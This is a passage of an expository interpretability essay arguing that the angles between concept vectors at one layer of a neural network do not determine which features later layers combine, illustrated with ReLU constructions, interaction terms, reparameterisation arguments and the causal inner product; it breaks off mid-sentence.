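# Why the angles between concept vectors do not fix what a neural network computes from them

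## Concept vectors, angles and the inference from geometry to computation

A concept vector is a direction in a neural network's internal space that corresponds to some property of the input, such as "this text is in French". Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, extract many of these vectors and measure the angles and distances between them. Vectors for related concepts often lie close together. But these measurements describe only how the vectors lie at one layer, so they don't establish the tempting inference that later layers use nearby concepts together and handle concepts at right angles to each other separately.

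### Activations, features and concept vectors

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and transforms that list layer by layer. The numbers at a given layer are called that layer's activations. A list of d numbers is also a vector in d-dimensional space, so it has a length and forms angles with other vectors. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, every token (a word or a piece of one) has its own activation vector at each layer. In GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, each of these vectors has 768 entries.

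Most of this research now assumes the view of the transformer that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A token's vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each later component takes the current vector as input and adds its output back to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. According to *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), attention heads bring in information from the current and earlier positions in the text, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works only on the current position. A component "reads" a direction when it takes the inner product of the activations with a fixed vector, and it "writes" a direction when it adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the stream.

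The MLP matters most for how features combine. It applies a linear map to the activation vector h, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and applies a second linear map. The simplest common choice of function is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With this choice, a single neuron computes ReLU(r·h + c), where r is its read vector and c is a constant called the bias, and then writes its output vector, scaled by the result. This description is simplified. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that real transformer blocks also contain layer normalization, softmax functions in attention, and sometimes gated MLPs. All of these are nonlinear too, so features can also combine outside the MLP.

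A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature has a direction of its own and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". For two features A and B that are either present (1) or absent (0), the linear picture is

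h = h₀ + a·v_A + b·v_B

where a and b are the feature values, v_A and v_B are the concept vectors, and h₀ holds everything else.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are linear directions) from a weak one (some are), and lists counterexamples to the strong version. For instance, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. A circle has no single direction, so the question about angles applies only to features that have one.

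Researchers obtain concept vectors in three main ways. The most direct is a difference of means, which is the average activation over examples that have the property minus the average over examples that lack it. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes vectors built from such contrasts as the ones usually used for steering, the practice of adding a concept vector during a run to change the output. A difference of means captures whatever differs between the two sets of examples, including differences the researcher did not intend.

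A linear probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Its weights also form a vector. The result depends heavily on how researchers define the property. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, in which probes for "black or white piece" reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece or yours" reached 99%.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide concept vectors without labels. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of the network they are studying. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into z = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc), a long list of feature values with few nonzero entries, and its decoder reconstructs h approximately as W_dec·z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec then serves as a concept vector. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev,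 Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used SAEs with about 16,000 features on activation vectors of 2,304 numbers. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the encoder weights as gates that determine when a feature is active and the decoder weights as the content that enters the residual stream, so it compares features by their decoder weights.

These methods yield different kinds of object. A difference of means or a decoder column estimates the vector that the network adds when a feature is present, while a probe estimates a read vector. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) explains that a probe is a linear function on the space of activations, so adding it to an activation as if it were a concept vector confuses two spaces. The two kinds of vector can also form very different angles. Suppose v_A is (1, 0) and v_B is (0.5, 0.87), which puts them 60 degrees apart. A vector that reads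 A without picking up any of B must be perpendicular to v_B, which places it 30 degrees from v_A, on the side away from v_B. The corresponding read vector for B lies 30 degrees from v_B, on the side away from v_A, so the two read vectors are 120 degrees apart. Anyone who reports "the angle between two concepts" therefore has to state which vectors they measured.

### Angles, distances and superposition

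The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Some studies report distances instead, but for vectors of length 1 this makes no difference. Expanding the square gives

|u − v|² = |u|² + |v|² − 2u·v = 2 − 2cos(u, v)

so either number fixes the other. Two unit vectors at 60 degrees are a distance of 1 apart, and two perpendicular ones about 1.41. Whatever holds for angles below therefore holds for these distances as well.

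A space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular vectors, but networks seem to represent many more features than they have dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues called this superposition and demonstrated it in small networks trained to compress and reconstruct a set of features. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network kept depended on how rarely they occurred. When features were common, it kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite vectors. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

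Features interfere with each other when their vectors are not orthogonal. Neighbouring vectors in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of about 0.31, so reading one feature along its own direction gives 0.31 when only its neighbour is present. If features are rare, this interference is rare too, and a nonlinear function can remove many of the small errors. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the extreme case of two features in a single dimension. As the features become sparser, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

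The pentagon gives some reason for caution about inferring computation from angles. The network was trained to reproduce each feature unchanged, and no target depended on two features at once. Neighboring features ended up 72 degrees apart because the network had to represent more features than it had dimensions.

Right angles between concept vectors should also be interpreted with care, because almost any two vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle between two random directions averages exactly 1/d. For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, this gives a typical cosine of about 0.036, or an angle of roughly 88 degrees. Lee and colleagues report that this weakened an earlier claim that concepts which can vary independently have perpendicular vectors under a suitable inner product, since the vectors of random concepts are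 nearly perpendicular too.

### What it means to combine two features

A later quantity in the network depends computationally on a feature if it changes when someone intervenes to change that feature and leaves the rest alone. It can depend on two features without combining them. Suppose one component produces a + b. Both features matter, but the effect of A is the same whether or not B is present. Combination in the stronger sense means that the effect of one feature depends on the other, and the interaction term measures exactly this. If f(a, b) is the later quantity for given values of A and B, the interaction term is

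f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

The interaction between A and B is the effect of adding A when B is present minus the effect when B is absent. If it is not zero, the output depends on A and B jointly. The table gives its value for four logical functions.

| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | A XOR B | A and not B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
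| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction term | | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of the two features is present, and it has the largest interaction of the four.

A linear readout of added concept vectors cannot make the effect of one concept depend on whether another is present. Let the readout be f = r·h + c, with h = h₀ + a·v_A + b·v_B, where a and b are 1 when concepts A and B are present and 0 when they are absent. Adding A changes f by r·v_A whether or not B is present. This holds for every r, c and pair of vectors, so it does not depend on the angle between v_A and v_B.

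The angle still affects the readout in another way. If r equals v_A, so that the component reads A along its own concept vector, and both concept vectors have length 1, feature B shifts the result by the cosine of the angle between them. This interference can be large, but it is the same with or without A, so it causes an error in reading A and does not combine A with B.

A nonlinear function can also compute an interaction between features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that ReLU(a + b − 1) equals A AND B, because the sum exceeds the threshold only if both features are present. This neuron requires a read vector r with r·v_A = 1 and r·v_B = 1, and a bias of −1 (taking h₀ as zero). With a bias of 0, the same neuron outputs a + b, and the interaction term vanishes. The result depends on how each concept vector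 lies relative to the read vector and on the bias, and neither condition involves the angle between v_A and v_B.

An interaction term is defined for a particular quantity on a particular scale. Suppose a language model is about to predict the word "chien", where A is "the text is in French" and B is "the text mentions a dog". Before conversion into a probability, the word's score relative to all alternatives together is −8 with neither feature, and each feature adds 3. The interaction is zero on the scale of scores. The probabilities are about 0.0003 with neither feature, 0.007 with either one, and 0.12 with both, which gives an interaction of about 0.11. The output probability therefore looks much like an AND, even though nothing in the layers before the final conversion combined the two features.

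### Four relations that are easy to confuse

Interpretability papers call features "related", "connected" or "interacting" in several senses, including closeness of direction, measured by the cosine between two concept vectors, and co-occurrence, which is how often two features are active on the same input. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that neither constrains the other, even for SAEs that reconstruct the activations perfectly. For example, two SAE units can have the same decoder direction, and so a cosine of 1, but never be active on the same input, while two units with perpendicular decoder directions can have activations that rise and fall together across all inputs.

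The mismatch also appears in experiments. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched vectors learned by SAEs with 22 features, which the experimenters could present one at a time. In a degraded SAE, one vector had a cosine of 0.92 with its feature, above the study's 0.90 threshold for successful recovery, but was not active on any of 500 samples that contained only that feature. A good SAE produced two such cases, both with cosines above 0.9999.

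Co-occurrence can also be mistaken for joint use. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) rank candidate interactions with a score that has the same form as the interaction term but uses averages over observed text. The score is the mean of a target feature when sources A and B are both active, minus its mean when A is active, minus its mean when B is active, plus its overall mean. Correlations between the sources therefore affect the score. If the target is simply a + b, the score is zero when A and B occur independently, positive when they occur together less often than chance, and negative when they do so more often. Droste and colleagues rightly use the score to select candidates first and then intervene on the network to check them.

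Two components can also be related because one writes to directions that the other reads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) measures this relation from the weights for every eligible pair of components in a model, about 630 million pairs in GPT-2 small. For two neurons, the measure reduces to the absolute cosine between the vector that the earlier neuron writes and the vector that the later one reads. This cosine affects computation because it sets how much of the earlier neuron's output reaches the later one. But a table of angles between concept vectors does not contain it, because it compares a write vector with a read vector. Wang also notes that the map shows which connections the weights permit, regardless of how much the model uses them on actual text. An article in the online Transformer Circuits Thread warns that large weights of this kind can connect components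 that never interact on the data, and that such weights may be irrelevant to the model's behaviour or even harmful to it.

Joint nonlinear use is the last of the four relations and the only one that the interaction term measures. It requires both features to reach a nonlinear step that responds to them together. Two features can reach the same neuron without interacting, as the neuron with output a + b showed. They can also have the same effect without interacting. Suvorikova and colleagues point out that a linear map can send two perpendicular directions to the same change in the output. The features are then interchangeable downstream, with a cosine of 0 and an interaction of 0.

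### The inference under examination

With these distinctions in place, the reasoning from angles to computation looks like this:

1. The network represents features A and B by adding the vectors v_A and v_B to its activations.
2. The angle between v_A and v_B is much smaller than chance would produce.
3. Later layers combine features whose vectors are close, and process features with perpendicular vectors independently.
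4. Therefore, later layers of this network combine A and B.

If the angle is "close to 90 degrees" instead of "much smaller than chance would produce", the same third premise leads to the conclusion that the network keeps A and B separate. Researchers can check the first two premises at a single layer. The inference also depends on the third, which is a general claim about how networks work.

Laptev and colleagues give a fairly careful example of this reasoning. To find the origin of a feature from an SAE at a layer's output, they compute the cosine similarity between its decoder vector and every decoder vector in three other SAEs: one on the layer's input, one on the output of its attention heads and one on the output of its MLP. A close match only in the layer's input suggests that the feature was already there and passed through, while a close match only in the MLP or attention output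 suggests that the layer created it. If both the input and one of the modules contain a match, they conclude that the module probably processed an existing feature. If nothing matches, they concede that cosine similarity alone cannot easily explain the feature. They chain these matches from layer to layer into a "flow graph" and present the method as a way to identify the model's computational graph without additional data.

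Besides comparing cosines, they removed the matched predecessor from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and checked whether the later feature switched off. Removing the closest match worked far better than removing a random one of the five closest, and they concluded that similarity carries information about causal dependence.

Cosine matching is well suited to following one feature as it persists, or to identifying when a module writes it. The residual stream is a sum, so a vector that the MLP writes at some layer is still present in that layer's output, and an SAE there will tend to find it. Cosine matching is much less suited to finding what a new feature was computed from. Suppose an MLP neuron detects French and dogs together and writes a vector perpendicular to both. The method will correctly attribute the new feature to the MLP, but the graph will omit French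 and dogs, the two inputs that caused it, because neither of their vectors resembles the result. Droste and colleagues point out more generally that decoder cosine does not test whether two features are active on the same tokens, whether one changes the other, or whether the relation depends on what the stream already contained. In their interventions on a small model, 88.0% of the strong effects involved no cosine of 0.7 or more.

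The objection to the third premise is that static geometry underdetermines computation. The term comes from the philosophy of science, where evidence underdetermines a theory if a rival theory fits it equally well. To define it exactly here, let W be the matrix whose columns are the concept vectors at one layer. The matrix of their inner products, WᵀW, determines every length and angle, so Shi and colleagues call it the feature geometry. Static geometry underdetermines computational dependency if two networks can have the same WᵀW for the same features but different interaction terms in some later quantity. In the clearest case, the two networks are identical through the layer where one measures the angles and differ only in the weights after it.

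One such pair of networks is enough to show that the conclusion does not follow from the angles alone. Angles could still be useful evidence, because training might rarely produce networks for which the inference fails, but we can only learn how rare these are by experimenting on trained networks. We can prove algebraically that such pairs exist, and with two features, we can construct them at almost any angle using a single hidden layer.

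## Two features at any angle: one geometry, many computations

Take two features A and B whose concept vectors have length 1 and form an angle θ. To keep the formulas short, call the vectors u and v. When only these two features vary, the activation vector is

h = a·u + b·v

where a and b are 1 or 0 as before. (A constant h₀ changes nothing, because the biases of the next layer can cancel it.) At every angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees, one hidden layer of ReLU neurons can compute any logical function of A and B from h. The derivation is elementary algebra and does not rest on a result from the literature.

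### Reading each feature without the other

Reading A along u gives a + b·cos θ, which includes the interference from B described earlier. Subtracting cos θ·v from u removes it. The remaining vector is perpendicular to v, since (u − cos θ·v)·v = cos θ − cos θ = 0, and its inner product with u is 1 − cos²θ = sin²θ. Dividing by sin²θ, and doing the same for B, gives two read vectors:

r_A = (u − cos θ·v) / sin²θ

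r_B = (v − cos θ·u) / sin²θ

Now r_A·u = 1 and r_A·v = 0, while r_B·u = 0 and r_B·v = 1, so r_A·h = a and r_B·h = b, with no interference. The angle between the read vectors is 180° − θ, which is why they were 120° apart in the earlier 60° example.

Hänni and colleagues also define read vectors separately from concept vectors. They count features as linearly represented if each has a read vector that recovers its value to within a small error ε on every input. They note that concept vectors can sometimes serve as their own read vectors, if they are almost perpendicular.

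The matrix with rows r_A and r_B is the pseudoinverse of the matrix with columns u and v, which is the standard way to undo a linear map as well as possible. Training can produce such weights. Shi and colleagues describe a small network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained to apply ReLU to each of 100 features with only 50 neurons. Its output weights matched a scaled pseudoinverse of its input weights with a cosine of 0.996. This happened when the loss was the fourth power of the error, but with the usual squared error the network handled half the features and dropped the rest.

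### From two readings to AND, XOR and the rest

The sum and the difference of the two readings are

p = (r_A + r_B)·h = a + b

q = (r_A − r_B)·h = a − b

and three of the functions from the earlier table then take one or two neurons each:

AND = ReLU(p − 1)

XOR = ReLU(p) − 2·ReLU(p − 1)

A and not B = ReLU(q)

The following table checks every combination of inputs.

| A | B | p | ReLU(p) | AND: ReLU(p − 1) | XOR: ReLU(p) − 2·ReLU(p − 1) | q | A and not B: ReLU(q) |
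|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The angle affects only the read vectors, which turn h into a and b. The rest of the calculation is the same whether the angle is 10 degrees or 170.

XOR requires two neurons, whatever the angle between the two feature vectors. The input to a neuron is a linear function of h plus a constant, so its values for "neither" and "both" have the same sum as its values for "A alone" and "B alone". A single neuron for XOR would need zero or negative values for "neither" and "both" and positive values for "A alone" and "B alone", which is impossible because the two sums are equal.

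The same two neurons can also compute several functions, depending on their output weights. Both read h along r_A + r_B, one with a bias of 0 and the other with a bias of −1, and the output is w₁·ReLU(p) + w₂·ReLU(p − 1). The weights (0, 1) give AND, (1, −1) give OR, (1, −2) give XOR, and (1, 0) give the sum a + b. The interaction term of this output equals w₂, because ReLU(p) contributes 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 and ReLU(p − 1) contributes 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Four networks can therefore share their concept vectors, input weights, biases and hidden activations, and still compute four different functions of A and B, one of which, the sum, has no interaction between them.

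For any other function, three neurons with the outputs ReLU(r_A·h) = a, ReLU(r_B·h) = b and ReLU(p − 1) = ab are enough, since

f(a, b) = f(0,0) + [f(1,0) − f(0,0)]·a + [f(0,1) − f(0,0)]·b + I·ab

where I is the interaction term. This covers all 16 logical functions of two features, and graded responses too. I can have any value at any given angle.

Many language models use smoother functions than ReLU. These give approximately the same results, and the approximation improves as the weights grow. Gated MLPs make the construction easier because they multiply two readings of h, and the product of a and b is AND.

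Hänni and colleagues prove a related theorem that allows for reading errors. If two features are linearly represented with error ε, then two neurons suffice to represent both their AND and their OR with some error ε′. The theorem has no condition on the angle, but it does not specify how large ε′ is. The size matters because even the linear function (a + b)/2 − 1/4, whose interaction term is zero, is within 1/4 of AND in every row. ReLU(p − 1) is a stronger result because it matches AND exactly.

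A right angle doesn't guarantee that a network can combine two features cleanly. In another example from the same paper, the inputs fill a square around the origin, with A present where the first coordinate x₁ is positive and B present where the second coordinate x₂ is positive. The read vectors are perpendicular, but some inputs with a feature lie arbitrarily close to inputs without it. A layer with finite weights changes its output only gradually, so it can't produce a clean 0 or 1 there. The paper also claims that no MLP layer makes A AND B linearly separable on this square. This seems wrong, because x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) equals the smaller of the two coordinates, which is positive exactly when both features are present.

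### What the angle costs

The angle does affect how accurately a network can compute each function. Suppose that h also contains random noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. A read vector r turns this into noise of σ·|r| in the reading, so a longer read vector means a noisier result. The sum and difference of the read vectors simplify to

r_A + r_B = (u + v)/(1 + cos θ), with length √(2/(1 + cos θ))

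r_A − r_B = (u − v)/(1 − cos θ), with length √(2/(1 − cos θ))

and r_A alone has length 1/sin θ. Some values are:

| Angle between u and v | Length for reading A alone | Length for AND and XOR (from p) | Length for "A and not B" (from q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 5.76 | 1.00 | 11.5 |
| 60° | 1.15 | 1.15 | 2.00 |
| 90° | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 170° | 5.76 | 11.5 | 1.00 |

At 170 degrees u and v almost cancel, so the activation vector with both features present has length only 0.17. Because p has to rise from 0 to 2 over that distance, its read vector must have length 11.5. At 10 degrees the activation vectors for "A alone" and "B alone" are 0.17 apart, and q has to change from −1 to 1 between them.

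Suppose the noise is normally distributed with σ = 0.1, and a later layer classifies both features as present whenever p is above 1.5. The layer will mistake one feature for two in about 1 in 5,000 cases at 90 degrees and 1 in 3 at 170 degrees. A better circuit could not eliminate the errors at 170 degrees, because the activation vectors for "neither" and "both" are only 0.17 apart, and even an ideal test would confuse them in 19% of cases.

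The most robust angle therefore depends on the function. AND is most robust when the vectors nearly coincide, "A and not B" when they are nearly opposite, and reading each feature by itself when they are perpendicular. This weakly supports the idea that networks place features close together if later layers combine them with AND. The support is weak because AND gains little from closeness and the other functions lose much more. Moving the vectors from 90 degrees to 10 shortens the read vector for AND from 1.41 to 1.00, but lengthens the one for "A and not B" from 1.41 to 11.5 and the one for A alone from 1.00 to 5.76. If any later component has to read the features separately, moving them closer lengthens its read vector by more than it shortens the one for AND.

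The length of the read vectors needed for XOR depends on the circuit as well as the angle. XOR also equals |a − b|, the absolute value of q, and Elhage and colleagues point out that two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network could compute XOR at any angle with read vectors no longer than 1.41 by using p for angles below 90 degrees and q for larger ones.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) compares vectors for 1,036 concepts in several models. At layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba, the vector for warmth versus coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with the vector for empathy versus indifference, an angle of about 19 degrees. If we treat both concepts as either present or absent, AND requires a read vector of length 1.01, while "warmth without empathy" requires one of length 5.9. The median cosine between warmth and the other 1,035 concepts is 0.163,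 which gives lengths of 1.31 and 1.55. For a typical pair, the two functions therefore require read vectors of similar length.

There is evidence that such difficulties affect how real models behave. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) predicts errors on combinations of concepts from the cosines among the relevant vectors, and most of the similarity measures it compares are predictive in most settings. Its measure of the least similar pair uses the absolute value of the cosine, so it treats 10 and 170 degrees alike. That fits the difficulty of reading each feature separately, which is equal at these two angles, but not the difficulty of computing AND, which differs by a factor of more than 11. The paper's examples also specify in advance which concepts the model has to combine, so the measures predict how often it will fail at a given combination, not which combinations it computes.

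### Parallel and opposite vectors

At exactly 0 degrees, u and v are the same vector and h = (a + b)·u. The formula for r_A would divide by zero, but p can still be read using u itself, which has length 1. AND, OR and XOR can therefore still be computed, but "A and not B" cannot, because A alone and B alone produce the same activation vector.

Even very close concept vectors in real models may be distinct. *From Stories to Features* estimated each concept vector from separate halves of its stories to measure the noise in the estimate. For every concept in three models, the distance to the nearest other concept vector was more than 2.4 times this noise.

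At 180 degrees, h = (a − b)·u, so projecting h onto u now gives q. The network can still compute "A and not B", as well as XOR by taking an absolute value. It cannot compute AND or OR from h, because the two vectors cancel when both features are present, which makes h the same as when neither is. As Shi and colleagues note, no decoder, however complex, can distinguish two patterns that share an activation vector.

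Each of these extremes rules out half of the 16 logical functions. Only XOR, its negation and the two constant functions remain possible at both. This is perhaps surprising, since XOR has the largest interaction term of the four functions in the earlier table.

The losses at 0 and 180 degrees also depend on u and v having equal lengths. If v points the same way as u but is twice as long, then h = (a + 2b)·u, and the four combinations of a and b give 0, 1, 2 and 3 times u. One hidden layer can turn four distinct numbers into any four outputs. The cosine is 1 whether or not the lengths are equal, so the two cases look the same in a table of cosines.

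For vectors of equal length, "at any angle" thus means that u and v must be linearly independent, with neither a multiple of the other. With three or more features, checking each pair is not enough. Shi and colleagues give the example of three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Any two are independent, but all three add up to zero, so no later layer can distinguish an input that has all three features from one that has none. In such cases, the angles do show that there is a function no later layer can compute, because the matrix of inner products WᵀW has determinant zero exactly when the concept vectors are dependent.

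### Three features and two networks

Suppose three features have linearly independent vectors. A is "the text is in French", B is "the text is in Spanish" and C is "the text mentions a dog". The cosine between A and B is 0.9, and the other two cosines are 0.1. These numbers are invented, but any linearly independent set would work. The columns of W(WᵀW)⁻¹ are read vectors r_A, r_B and r_C, each of which recovers one feature and is unaffected by the other two.

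Two networks share this layer and everything before it. The next layer of the first network contains the neuron ReLU((r_A + r_B)·h − 1), which detects French together with Spanish, as in a bilingual phrase book. In the second network, the neuron is ReLU((r_A + r_C)·h − 1), which detects French together with dogs and would help to predict the word "chien". The interaction term is 1 for A and B and 0 for A and C in the first network, and the reverse in the second.

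Ranking the pairs by cosine puts French and Spanish first in both networks, which is right for the first network and wrong for the second. Ranking them by how close they are to perpendicular, clustering the vectors, and choosing a threshold don't help either, because any method that uses only the angles must give the same answer for both networks.

The neurons differ in their sensitivity to noise here too. The read vector for French AND dog has length 2.48, compared with 1.03 for French AND Spanish, because it has to pick up French without the nearly parallel Spanish. This makes the French AND dog neuron about 2.4 times as sensitive to noise, which is tolerable if the noise is small. The French AND Spanish neuron is less sensitive, but it is useless for predicting "chien".

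*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) defines the "feature influence" of an input feature as the number of output features that flipping it can change, for at least one setting of the other inputs. In the first network, B has an influence of 1 and C has an influence of 0. In the second, these values are reversed. Feature influence depends only on the function from inputs to outputs, so changing the concept vectors without changing the function would not affect it.

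### The geometry of the next layer's weights

Read vectors are directions too, so the difference between the two networks is still geometric, but it is not in the angles between concept vectors. Besides the feature geometry G = WᵀW, Shi and colleagues define M = VᵀW, which holds the inner products between a reader's vectors (the columns of V) and the concept vectors. Changing the reader changes M but not G. The two networks have the same G, but the row of M for the new neuron is (1, 1, 0) in the first and (1, 0, 1) in the second.

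*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes computation in a similar way. Each feature at one layer depends on only some of the features at the layer before, and an MLP implements these dependencies through its learned weights. M alone still doesn't identify the function, because the networks for AND, OR, XOR and the plain sum all had the same two neurons, and so the same M, and differed only in their output weights. An analysis of the weights therefore has to include the biases, the nonlinearity and the output weights along with the read vectors.

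We can put a lower bound on how much information the weights must add. Shi and colleagues review such a bound for a single network design that, with suitable parameters, can compute a given list of n different ANDs in any order. There are n! possible orders, so in the worst case the parameters must contain on the order of n·log n bits. The concept vectors of the inputs can be the same for every order, in which case the angles between them supply none of these bits.

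## One computation, many geometries

The French, Spanish and dog example showed that networks with the same angles between concept vectors can compute different functions. Those angles can also change, sometimes drastically, without changing the function a network computes.

### Changing the angles and undoing the change

Take any invertible matrix T, and multiply the weights that write the activation vector h by T. Every h becomes Th, and every concept vector v becomes Tv. Then multiply each read vector r in the next layer by the inverse transpose of T. The readings stay the same, because

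(T⁻ᵀr)·(Th) = r·h

so every later neuron receives the same number as before. But the matrix of inner products WᵀW becomes WᵀTᵀTW. If the concept vectors are linearly independent, a suitable T gives them any set of angles that independent vectors can have.

In the earlier example, French and Spanish had a cosine of 0.9, and each had a cosine of 0.1 with dogs. One choice of T makes all three vectors perpendicular to each other. Another gives French and dogs a cosine of 0.9 and French and Spanish a cosine of 0.1. The network with the neuron for French AND dog computes the same thing in every version, because M = VᵀW, the matrix of dot products between read vectors and concept vectors, stays the same. But ranking pairs by cosine gives the right pair in one version and the wrong pair in another.

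*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) classifies common measurements by which changes of coordinates preserve them. Any invertible linear map T preserves linear dependence, so parallel vectors stay parallel. T preserves angles only if it is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with uniform scaling, and it preserves distances only if there is no scaling. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem stating that, under specific conditions, a linear property of language models holds either in all models with the same output distribution or in none. An angle can't be such a property if T changes it without changing the output.

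### What normalisation layers prevent

Attention heads in a transformer can compute the same result from keys with different angles between them. A head compares two tokens through the inner product of a query vector and a key vector. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix T and all keys by T⁻ᵀ preserves these inner products, so the angles between keys depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Yao and colleagues show that rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to their position, restricts the choice of T but still lets cosines change. Their example is KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding tokens whose keys have similar directions. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two versions of the same model that have identical outputs.

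However, most concept vectors come from the residual stream, where normalisation layers restrict T. The common RMS normalisation divides the activation vector by its root mean square before a component uses it, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Replacing h with Th makes the divisor proportional to |Th| instead of |h|. The next weights can undo T, but they can't correct for the ratio |Th|/|h|, which varies between inputs unless T is a rotation or reflection, up to a constant factor. Since those maps preserve all angles, this is a good objection to applying the argument about T directly to the residual stream.

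It rules out changing the angles with no effect at all, but they can still change a lot with very little effect. Suppose h₀ has length 100, v_A and v_B are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and s is another unit vector, perpendicular to all three, that no later component reads. Replacing v_A and v_B with v_A + 3s and v_B + 3s reduces the angle between them from 90 degrees to about 26 (a cosine of 0.9). The only effect on later components is that normalisation makes their input smaller, by less than 0.2%. Whether a trained transformer has such unread directions is an empirical question.

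### The causal inner product

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) consider which inner product should define angles at a language model's output. The model gives each context x a vector λ(x) and each word y a vector γ(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). For any invertible matrix T, replacing γ(y) with Tγ(y) and λ(x) with T⁻ᵀλ(x) leaves these probabilities unchanged. Training depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, so it does not single out an inner product for defining angles.

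Normalisation does little to restrict the geometry. Any invertible matrix is a rotation, then a stretch along the coordinate axes, then another rotation (counting reflections as rotations). The rest of the network can absorb the first rotation, which comes before the final RMS normalisation. The learned gains can supply the stretch, and the second rotation does not change angles. A model with separate input and output vectors for words can therefore have any of these geometries at its output.

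Park and colleagues propose to choose the inner product by meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show, while English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not. A causal inner product is one that makes all separable concepts perpendicular. To find one, they assume that the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. This leads to a family of inner products, from which they choose

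⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Applying T turns the covariance into T·Cov(γ)·Tᵀ, and T cancels from the formula. The resulting angles are therefore the same in every version of the model, which is a real advantage over ordinary cosines. Multiplying by Cov(γ)⁻¹ also converts a concept's direction among the word vectors into a vector for steering. When Park and colleagues added the converted male-to-female vector to the context "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word in LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta.

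"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested the causal inner product on 27 concepts. In LLaMA-2, it made most pairs of concept vectors nearly perpendicular, except within groups of related concepts such as verb forms. The ordinary inner product gave similar results in this model for most pairs of concepts that can be varied independently. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the ordinary inner product failed to capture the concepts' meanings, while the causal one still worked.

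Requiring the vectors to be perpendicular does not determine their lengths, so the definition leaves d numbers free in d dimensions (4,096 for this LLaMA-2 model). Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers. The near-perpendicular results are also weak evidence, because random concepts produce them too. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* suggests this may happen because Cov(γ)⁻¹ equalises the spread of the word vectors in all directions, which can itself produce near-right angles.

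More basically, a causal inner product does not measure computational dependency. It makes separable concepts perpendicular by definition. Language and animal are separable because "dog", "cat", "chien" and "chat" all exist, so they are perpendicular whether or not an earlier neuron has combined French with dogs. Park and colleagues also do not address intermediate layers, where such combinations take place.

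### Networks that solve XOR

A hidden layer of ReLU neurons does not permit an arbitrary T, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. It still leaves the geometry surprisingly open. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer,

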